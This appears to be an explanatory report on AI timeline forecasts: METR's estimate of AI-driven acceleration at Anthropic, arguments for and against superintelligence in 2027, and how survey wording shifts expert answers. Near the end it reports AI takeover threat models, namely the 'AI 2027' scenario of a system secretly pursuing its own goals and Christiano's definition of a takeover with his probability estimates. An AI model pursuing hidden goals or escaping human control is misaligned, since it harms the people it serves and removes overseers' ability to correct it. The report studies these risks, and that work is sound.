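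The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

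METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did not want confidential information to help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The 80% matters more to a forecast than the doubling because, if AI is causing Anthropic's faster progress, each better model could speed up work on the next. If the cause is something else, the gain may be temporary. Outsiders can use public scores to argue about the 1.9, but they can't check the 80%. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis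 of bottlenecks too.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubled progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate has several steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
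2. Improving software takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, research speeds up with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. To sustain the faster pace as ideas get harder to find, the uplift has to keep growing, so today it may be about ten.

A tenfold uplift would be as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. This roughly matches the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

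### The case for 2027 and its critics

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast to 2027. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about the result of crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They now put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

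They used several methods, which gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most of the evidence comes from one company. One method extrapolates employees' reports of their own speed-up, and another extrapolates Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated. The earliest date comes from selecting the runs of their old model that fit METR's estimate. They also couldn't establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

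Mowshowitz expects very fast progress but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) is more skeptical in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He initially endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were changing their forecasts too much because of them.

Tadepalli first objects that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so Anthropic probably did. In one model he cites, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If Anthropic did add chips, the acceleration doesn't show that extra labour can raise the pace without more compute. Davidson relies on that premise to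 argue that the acceleration refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks.

He also distrusts the staff polls. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked its researchers to compare current AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so 1.3 probably understates the total benefit. The true speed-up could be well above 1.3 and well below 12, a range that includes both a gradual speed-up and an explosive one.

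His remaining objection is about the milestone. METR studied how far AI can automate AI research, not whether automated researchers could then build a system that outperforms experts in every field. Many people with long timelines expect the obstacle at the second step, because such a system might need data from fields outside AI research, so METR's findings should not change their minds about it.

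### Three stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the most developed account of that obstacle. It distinguishes three stages. The first is the invention of AI methods, which includes new models. The second is the development of applications, such as a product that does a particular job reliably. The third is diffusion, which takes as long as people and organisations need to change how they work.

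Each stage has its own limits. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the two authors, quotes many of their examples of these limits. At the invention stage, researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, so more papers or more automated researchers would not necessarily produce more new ideas.

AI applications develop slowly when errors have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but they took over two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI has to go beyond what people already know. To learn whether a drug or an economic policy works, someone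 has to try it on real people.

The evidence on AI adoption in "AI as Normal Technology" includes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The paper also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although that use accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

Separating invention from product development and adoption has a large effect on forecast dates. Suppose that inventing a system takes 2 years, turning it into dependable products takes 10 and adoption takes 20. If AI made invention instantaneous, society would feel the full effects after 30 years instead of 32. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept a steep METR trend and still expect slow change.

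The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It also says that the most important early adopters are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and are expert users. On self-driving cars, it argues that a teenager learns to drive within months, so the two decades spent on the technology reflect how much data current AI needs, and future AI may need far less.

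METR's findings support the point about AI companies, since Anthropic clearly uses its own models intensively. The reply is less convincing about the rest of the economy. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't delegated the treatment to it. A more data-efficient AI might need fewer clinical trials, but each trial would still last as long as patients take to recover. The forecast then depends on whether AI researchers can reach superintelligence using only what is available inside a computing centre, because the AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to overcome the later obstacles.

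### Whether the trend leads to AGI at all

Yann LeCun objects to relying on the trend at all. If LLMs are the wrong kind of system, no time horizon they reach will be long enough, and the wait depends on when someone invents the right kind.

LeCun described his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central component is a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action in the present situation. The system can then compare the predicted results of several plans with its goal and act on the best plan. Predicting every detail of a scene would be infeasible, so the world model predicts an abstract summary, a design LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture. For example, if a cup slides off a table, the model should predict that the cup will fall, but not how the light will glint on it.

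He has given two main reasons why making LLMs larger won't achieve the same thing. One is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the text that companies use to train the largest LLMs. The other is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of sending an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with this probability:

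(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer would almost never be right.

The second reason has not held up well. It assumes a model can't recover from a mistake, but current models often notice their errors and go back, especially when a program checks the work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. The argument about data is stronger, because neither that proof nor METR's software tasks require much knowledge of physical objects.

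Even so, LeCun's view is compatible with some early dates. He exempts mathematics and software development from his criticism of current AI, and much of AI research consists of the two. LLMs could become Automated Coders even if they understand physical objects less well than a toddler does. They might then help find the method LeCun thinks is missing, although he would presumably doubt that they could come up with the original idea.

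On 4 November 2026, six researchers, including Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, made the broader argument that the expectation of imminent AGI is baseless. Their paper, *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), responds to one in which Alan Chan and co-authors, including Hinton and Bengio, predict that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that superhuman AI will quickly follow.

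They object that Chan and his co-authors don't specify what kind of progress would produce this result. AI advances through better architectures, hardware, data and training environments, and any of these could become a bottleneck. Progress may also depend on conceptual advances, such as discoveries about cognition that nobody has made yet. No one can give a precise roadmap to AGI, so the forecast relies on AI systems working one out themselves. The six ask why machines should manage this if the people who build them can't, and call the prediction "pure speculation".

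They are right that nobody has a roadmap. But that ignorance supports a wide spread of dates, not confidence that AGI is far away, because the number of missing ideas could be small. The answer to their question about machines is that a system's builders needn't know the solutions it will find. Anthropic's engineers didn't know how to prove the Riemann hypothesis when they trained Claude. That example is limited, though, because the hypothesis had an exact statement and a computer could check the proof, whereas nobody has stated exactly what AGI requires.

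Hattiangadi and colleagues also wrote that there was no evidence that AI systems were even remotely likely to work out how to build AGI. METR's assessment, published the next day, is some evidence that AI can speed up AI research on well-defined tasks, but it doesn't show that AI can come up with a missing concept.

### What the two sides wrote together

A year earlier, some of the main opponents had tried to find out exactly where they disagreed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen wrote the November 2025 joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

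They began by fixing a term. "Strong AGI" in the statement means AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. With that settled, according to Asterisk, they agreed on these points among others:

- Before strong AGI, AI will behave like a normal technology. When it automates one task, people will move to others, and whatever remains will limit the overall pace.
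- If someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.
- AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and AI should not control critical systems.

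The second point shows that much of the quarrel had been about words. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone would soon build a machine as good as top humans at everything, but they had never claimed that such a machine would be like the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can develop strong AGI inside a laboratory, for instance by training larger LLMs, because it will have to learn through long contact with the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 considered it more likely than not that AI would automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. The two sides also disagreed about how far benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness. They share terms and understand each other's meaning, so this disagreement is about facts.

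The common ground has since shrunk. The AI 2027 team agreed only "barely" that strong AGI would not come before 2029, and a year later they put the chance of something very similar before 2028 at up to 65%. The statement quotes their opponents, Narayanan and Kapoor, as saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. By that standard, METR's finding counts somewhat against their thesis. But they also expected AI to take a gradually growing part in AI research, and a single year of faster progress at one company is consistent with that too.

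### Do the sceptics dispute the direction?

Williams argues that the best objections to short timelines concern only speed and scale. He divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will rapidly transform the world. He thinks a good sceptic can show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual, so the people making these predictions, whom he affectionately calls crazy, would still be "directionally correct".

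Several of the objections fit this description. Tadepalli disputes only how much AI is speeding up research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, but argue about how fast this will happen. Hattiangadi and her co-authors say that AGI is not imminent, and the unknown bottlenecks they cite would delay it but not necessarily prevent it.

LeCun is harder to classify. He expects machines to become more intelligent, so he agrees about the direction of AI as a whole. But he doesn't think LLMs will get there, and most short timelines extrapolate from LLMs. If he is right, those forecasters have mistaken progress in LLMs for progress toward more intelligent machines, which is more than an error about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to disputing the direction when they say that building larger models in a laboratory won't lead to strong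 AGI.

Some sceptics reject the direction outright, such as those who argue that mathematics can't capture what a mind does. Williams's claim is true partly because he leaves them out. He calls sceptics "responsible" only if they don't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. The claim is still useful because many people hear "AGI is not imminent" as "AGI is a fantasy", and most of the critics here argue only that it is not imminent.

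But agreement about direction does almost nothing to resolve the practical dispute, and a government that accepted only the direction would not know which side to listen to. Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier development immediately because they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI, even if reached gradually, is further off than anyone can reasonably foresee or plan for.

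## What expert surveys find, and how question wording changes the answer

Surveys of several hundred experts put human-level AI decades later than the AI Futures Project does, but the survey dates can also shift by decades depending on how the question is worded.

### How to read a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys about 60 superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

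In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year of arrival was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must beat top professionals in every desk job.

It is easy to drop the assumption and report that experts expect AGI by 2050. But an expert who thinks there is a 20% chance of no AGI this century has to spread only the remaining 80% over the years before 2100:

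| AGI by | Chance if it arrives this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The last column is approximate, because multiplying the medians of two separate answers doesn't give an exact median. It still suggests that the typical expert thinks AGI probably won't exist by 2050, and that the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. But it also suggests a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, which is too high for the 2050 median to justify ignoring early AGI.

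The institute asked when more than half of LEAP's panellists would accept that AGI exists, so the year also includes the time it takes them to agree. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2040. The arguments over GPT-6 Astra suggest that such a delay is plausible.

Even the institute's summary describes the milestone in two ways. Its main text uses the definition above, while a footnote describes a system that exceeds "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top human performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks would allow a system to fail in a few occupations. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a related complaint about an earlier wave, arguing that the institute's blog post lost nuances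 found in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but anyone quoting a LEAP figure would be wise to look up the original question.

### What the median hides

A median forecast of 2050 for AGI could come from a panel in which everyone is unsure but thinks 2050 is about the middle of the range. It could also come from a panel split evenly between members who are certain of 2035 and members who are certain of 2065, none of whom expect AGI in 2050.

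*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's first report, attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's uncertainty, so it doesn't capture the full range of opinion. Some panellists' ranges will lie mostly before 2050 and others' mostly after it.

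Averages can also hide movement in both directions. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10.

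Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. But over the same nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast of how much AI would matter by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

The Forecasting Research Institute has reported on two later waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth, which was about catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, held in June and July 2026. The tenth produced no new date for AGI, so the 2050 median still comes from a survey taken before GPT-6 Astra, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

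In the tenth wave, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. These economies have grown by about 2% a year for the past two decades. Growth of 5% would be extraordinary for a rich country, but much less than the sudden transformation that many people with short timelines predict. The typical expert on this panel seems to share some of Narayanan and Kapoor's belief in slow diffusion, even when told to assume that the technology advances quickly.

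### The same ability, 69 years apart

The best-known evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In October 2023 it heard from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report their answers to two questions about when AI would outperform people at everything:

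- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labour exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases, respondents were to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is the point. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, but in every survey they have been more than sixty years apart:

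| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation may well give a later date for automating all jobs. High-level machine intelligence would have to be able to do that occupation's tasks too, but the first question doesn't prompt respondents to think about them.

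People can accurately quote the same survey to argue that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 or not until 2116. A third estimate is closer to the earlier date. The surveyors asked how far each respondent's own area of AI had come towards human level during their time in it, and projected that pace forward. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for the question that gave 2047 and 93 for the one that gave 2116. But this method assumes a steady pace and treats each area separately, so it can't establish that 2047 is the better answer.

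The 2047 date and LEAP's 2050 come from different groups of people answering about different milestones, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become slightly more cautious since 2023. LEAP's milestone is easier to reach in that it excludes physical work, but harder in that the system must be on sale and half the panel must agree that it qualifies. LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy researchers.

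#### Naming the year or naming the probability

A survey can ask for a forecast by giving people a probability and asking for the year ("When will there be a 50% chance?") or by giving them a period and asking for the probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one version. The first group received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the second usually received periods of 10, 20 and 50 years.

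A consistent forecaster would give equivalent answers whether asked for years or probabilities. But the group that named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in about 2040, while the group that named probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Because respondents were assigned to the groups at random, the wording must have caused most of this difference. The effect went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

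The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it falls between two dates 17 years apart. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so 2047 isn't the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. A different reasonable method could produce a different date from the same answers.

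#### Wording and the chance of disaster

Wording also affects answers about catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A different random group was asked about the same outcomes resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The second group's median was probably higher because describing how a disaster might occur makes it easier to imagine.

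Researchers outside AI Impacts have found a far larger effect, with college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differing by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format of the question. They gave much lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI researchers who write "5%" may therefore really mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts doubts this, because someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to use a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. That is a reasonable reply, but nobody seems to have tested it by trying the other format on AI researchers.

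#### Has opinion changed, or only the question?

AI Impacts asks almost identical questions in each survey, so its results are better for measuring changes in opinion than for predicting when something will happen. Between 2022 and 2023, the two dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years. The survey had expanded from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have contributed.

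Comparisons between different surveys are much less reliable. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that somewhat or much slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But the 2023 question was about which speed of overall AI progress would make respondents most optimistic, whereas the new one covered only the most advanced systems and included the option of stopping. Some people could have chosen "current speed" in 2023 and "slow down" in 2026 without changing their minds. Researchers may well have become more worried, and recent events have given them reason to be, but comparing these two results doesn't establish that.

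AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ*, written by survey leader Katja Grace, still listed the results as "coming soon". The group doesn't appear to have published them since, so its latest available data come from the GPT-4 era.

### When a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's first report, from November 2025, contained a different sort of error. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

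The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress. The report and *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the panel, both presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would occur. But the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

To see how the two are related, let p be the chance of rapid progress, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it didn't. The best prediction of the average share is:

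p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a is 80% and b is 10%, a prediction of 23% implies that p is about 19%. If a is 90% and b is 20%, the same prediction implies that p is only 4%. Someone certain that progress will not be rapid could also answer 23%, if they expect that share of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. So we can't infer from the 23% how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and the announcement. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about panellists' choices on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. That would make a direct forecast impossible to score, but the votes could still be counted. It added that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, not just this question.

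These are fair points, but correcting the description of the answers could not fix the answers themselves. The question took up more than three pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering with a probability. Nobody knows how many others did the same. The eighth wave's AGI question also depends on what panellists will think in the future, but it avoids this flaw. More than half the panel agreeing that AGI exists is a definite event, so people can sensibly assign it a probability.

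In the slowest of the three scenarios, AI in 2030 could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. A critic also complained that this was far too ambitious, since anyone who expected less still had to choose one of the three. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that other people had said the slow scenario was already a reality in 2025. People therefore disagreed about how the scenario compared with the AI of the day, so two panellists could expect the same amount of progress and still choose different scenarios.

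### Would scaling current methods be enough?

Capability sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. It appeared in the society's March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and 76% of all respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

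This result concerns a method and doesn't include a date. LeCun would presumably agree with the 76%, and so could someone who expects AGI by 2030 because they think researchers will soon find whatever is missing. The figure therefore doesn't show that three quarters of experts have long timelines.

The meaning of "current AI approaches" has also become less clear. In early 2025, some people would have taken scaling to mean training larger models on more text. Others would have included reinforcement learning, which companies were already using to improve models' reasoning and have since used much more heavily. Respondents with the narrower meaning in mind could see the progress since then as support for their answer, because it took more than larger models and more text. Respondents who counted reinforcement learning as scaling would have more reason to reconsider.

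Models have improved a great deal since March 2025, as METR's time horizons and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrate. That doesn't establish that scaling will lead to AGI, but the 76% figure reflects opinions about the prospects of much weaker systems, and it would be useful to survey the same people again.

### Who answers, and who declines

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If the other 85% hold different views, the results could be misleading even if the questions were carefully worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, whereas critics of AI Impacts suspect that people who fear AI will cause human extinction are more eager to respond.

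Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part and explained why to *Scientific American* in January 2024. He thought many of the questions reflected the viewpoint of people worried about existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

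He is right about one of the prominent questions. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and then divide 100% among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Someone who sees a 10% chance of such machines, and a 5% chance of disaster if they exist, thinks the overall risk from them is 0.5% but would still answer 5%, which was the median. The separate questions about extinction or disempowerment didn't include this assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so the leading premise can't explain the survey's main result on risk.

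AI Impacts has several replies to the charge of self-selection:

- Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- It offered to pay participants, typically $50, so that people without strong opinions would have a reason to respond.
- About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
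- Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else.

The last reply is the strongest, because it shows that a committed minority of worried people didn't produce the median. It is less helpful against the opposite problem, that some researchers, like Dietterich, don't take part because they dislike the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Only twelve answered, and two of them gave reasons related to their opinions about AI. Grace writes that this tiny informal poll suggested such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, but considers that unlikely and thinks the effect on the results would be small even then.

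A rough calculation shows how much non-response could matter. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their views and would all have given less than 5%, while the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered. The 58% then falls to 53%, and the median remains at least 5%. If two in twelve non-respondents stayed away because of their views, the share falls to just under 50%, and the median drops slightly below 5%. So even on pessimistic assumptions, a large minority of the field takes the risk seriously, although the exact median is less certain than AI Impacts suggests.

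The one well-measured bias in who responded would make the published timelines slightly too late. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and as a group they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Correcting for this would probably shift the date by much less than the 17-year gap between the dates produced by the two ways of asking.

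## How timeline views relate to fear of catastrophe

AI Impacts asked researchers when human-level AI would arrive and, separately, how likely AI was to cause a disaster. Readers cannot infer a researcher's answer to one question from their answer to the other. Some people who expect AGI soonest are very afraid of it and others are not worried at all, and people who think it is far off also disagree about the danger.

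### Who is worried, and who expects AGI soon

This table places eleven well-known people based on their own statements. Each date is for the latest statement found from that person about how close AI is to AGI.

| Present AI and timeline | Catastrophe is unlikely, or the wrong worry | Catastrophe is a serious risk | Catastrophe is likely, or close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is here, or nearly | Huang (September 2026) | Altman (January 2026) | Nobody |
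| Not here, but probably within two decades | Nobody | Amodei, Hassabis (January 2026) | Christiano, Kokotajlo (November 2026), Yudkowsky (August 2025) |
| Far off, out of reach for LLMs, or a myth | LeCun (October 2026), Narayanan (November 2025), Bender (2025) | Marcus (November 2026) | Nobody |

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", though *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that he didn't specify a definition. The same month, he gave a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030 (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). He had sounded more cautious a few weeks earlier, when he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). His 0% estimate covers only the end of the world and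 only the next four years, so it is compatible with thinking that people might lose control of AI in 2040.

Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are in the middle column because all three signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The statement is weak evidence of what they think now, since it is old and gives no probability. They differ more on timelines. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman has said we are already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. Amodei expected "Nobel-level" research from AI in several fields within two years. Hassabis called present systems "nowhere near" AGI, which he defines as having every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists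 and artists. He expected AGI in five to ten years, after perhaps one or two more breakthroughs.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027. The scenario "AI 2027" reflects his view of the danger. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*'s (2025) summary, a fictional company finds signs that its newest system is pursuing goals of its own. Its leaders must either shut the system down and lose a race with China, or carry on and risk losing control. In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, MIRI won't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. *The Problem* says that if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the "expected outcome is human extinction".

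The three people in the bottom left cell have little in common. LeCun isn't worried about extinction at all. Narayanan expects slow change and recommends treating AI like other powerful technologies. Bender is worried about AI, but she considers catastrophe the wrong worry.

Marcus comes closest to "not soon but dangerous". He fears unreliable systems that people trust too much, a different worry from a superintelligence that outwits everyone. Stuart Russell's remark that the case for worry "isn't about imminence" supports this combination of views, and so do some sceptical forecasters in a 2023 study described below.

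Someone who believes that AI has reached human level and that we are therefore doomed would belong in the top right cell, but none of the eleven people is there. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky are the most afraid, and they mainly fear systems that don't exist yet. Eleven people are not a representative sample, but this suggests that people believe "already cooked" in both senses less often than the slogan implies.

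Agüera y Arcas doesn't fit in the table. He has said that AGI arrived with the first large language models, but *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) says that AGI "may arrive" through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any one model. He seems to be using the term in a more demanding sense there. The essay also says that people must learn to govern such societies, which is neither a prediction of disaster nor a reassurance.

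### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

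*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the transition, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

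Christiano gave numbers a week later in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more than" 10% if developers go full speed without precautions that slow them down. On the current trajectory, he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

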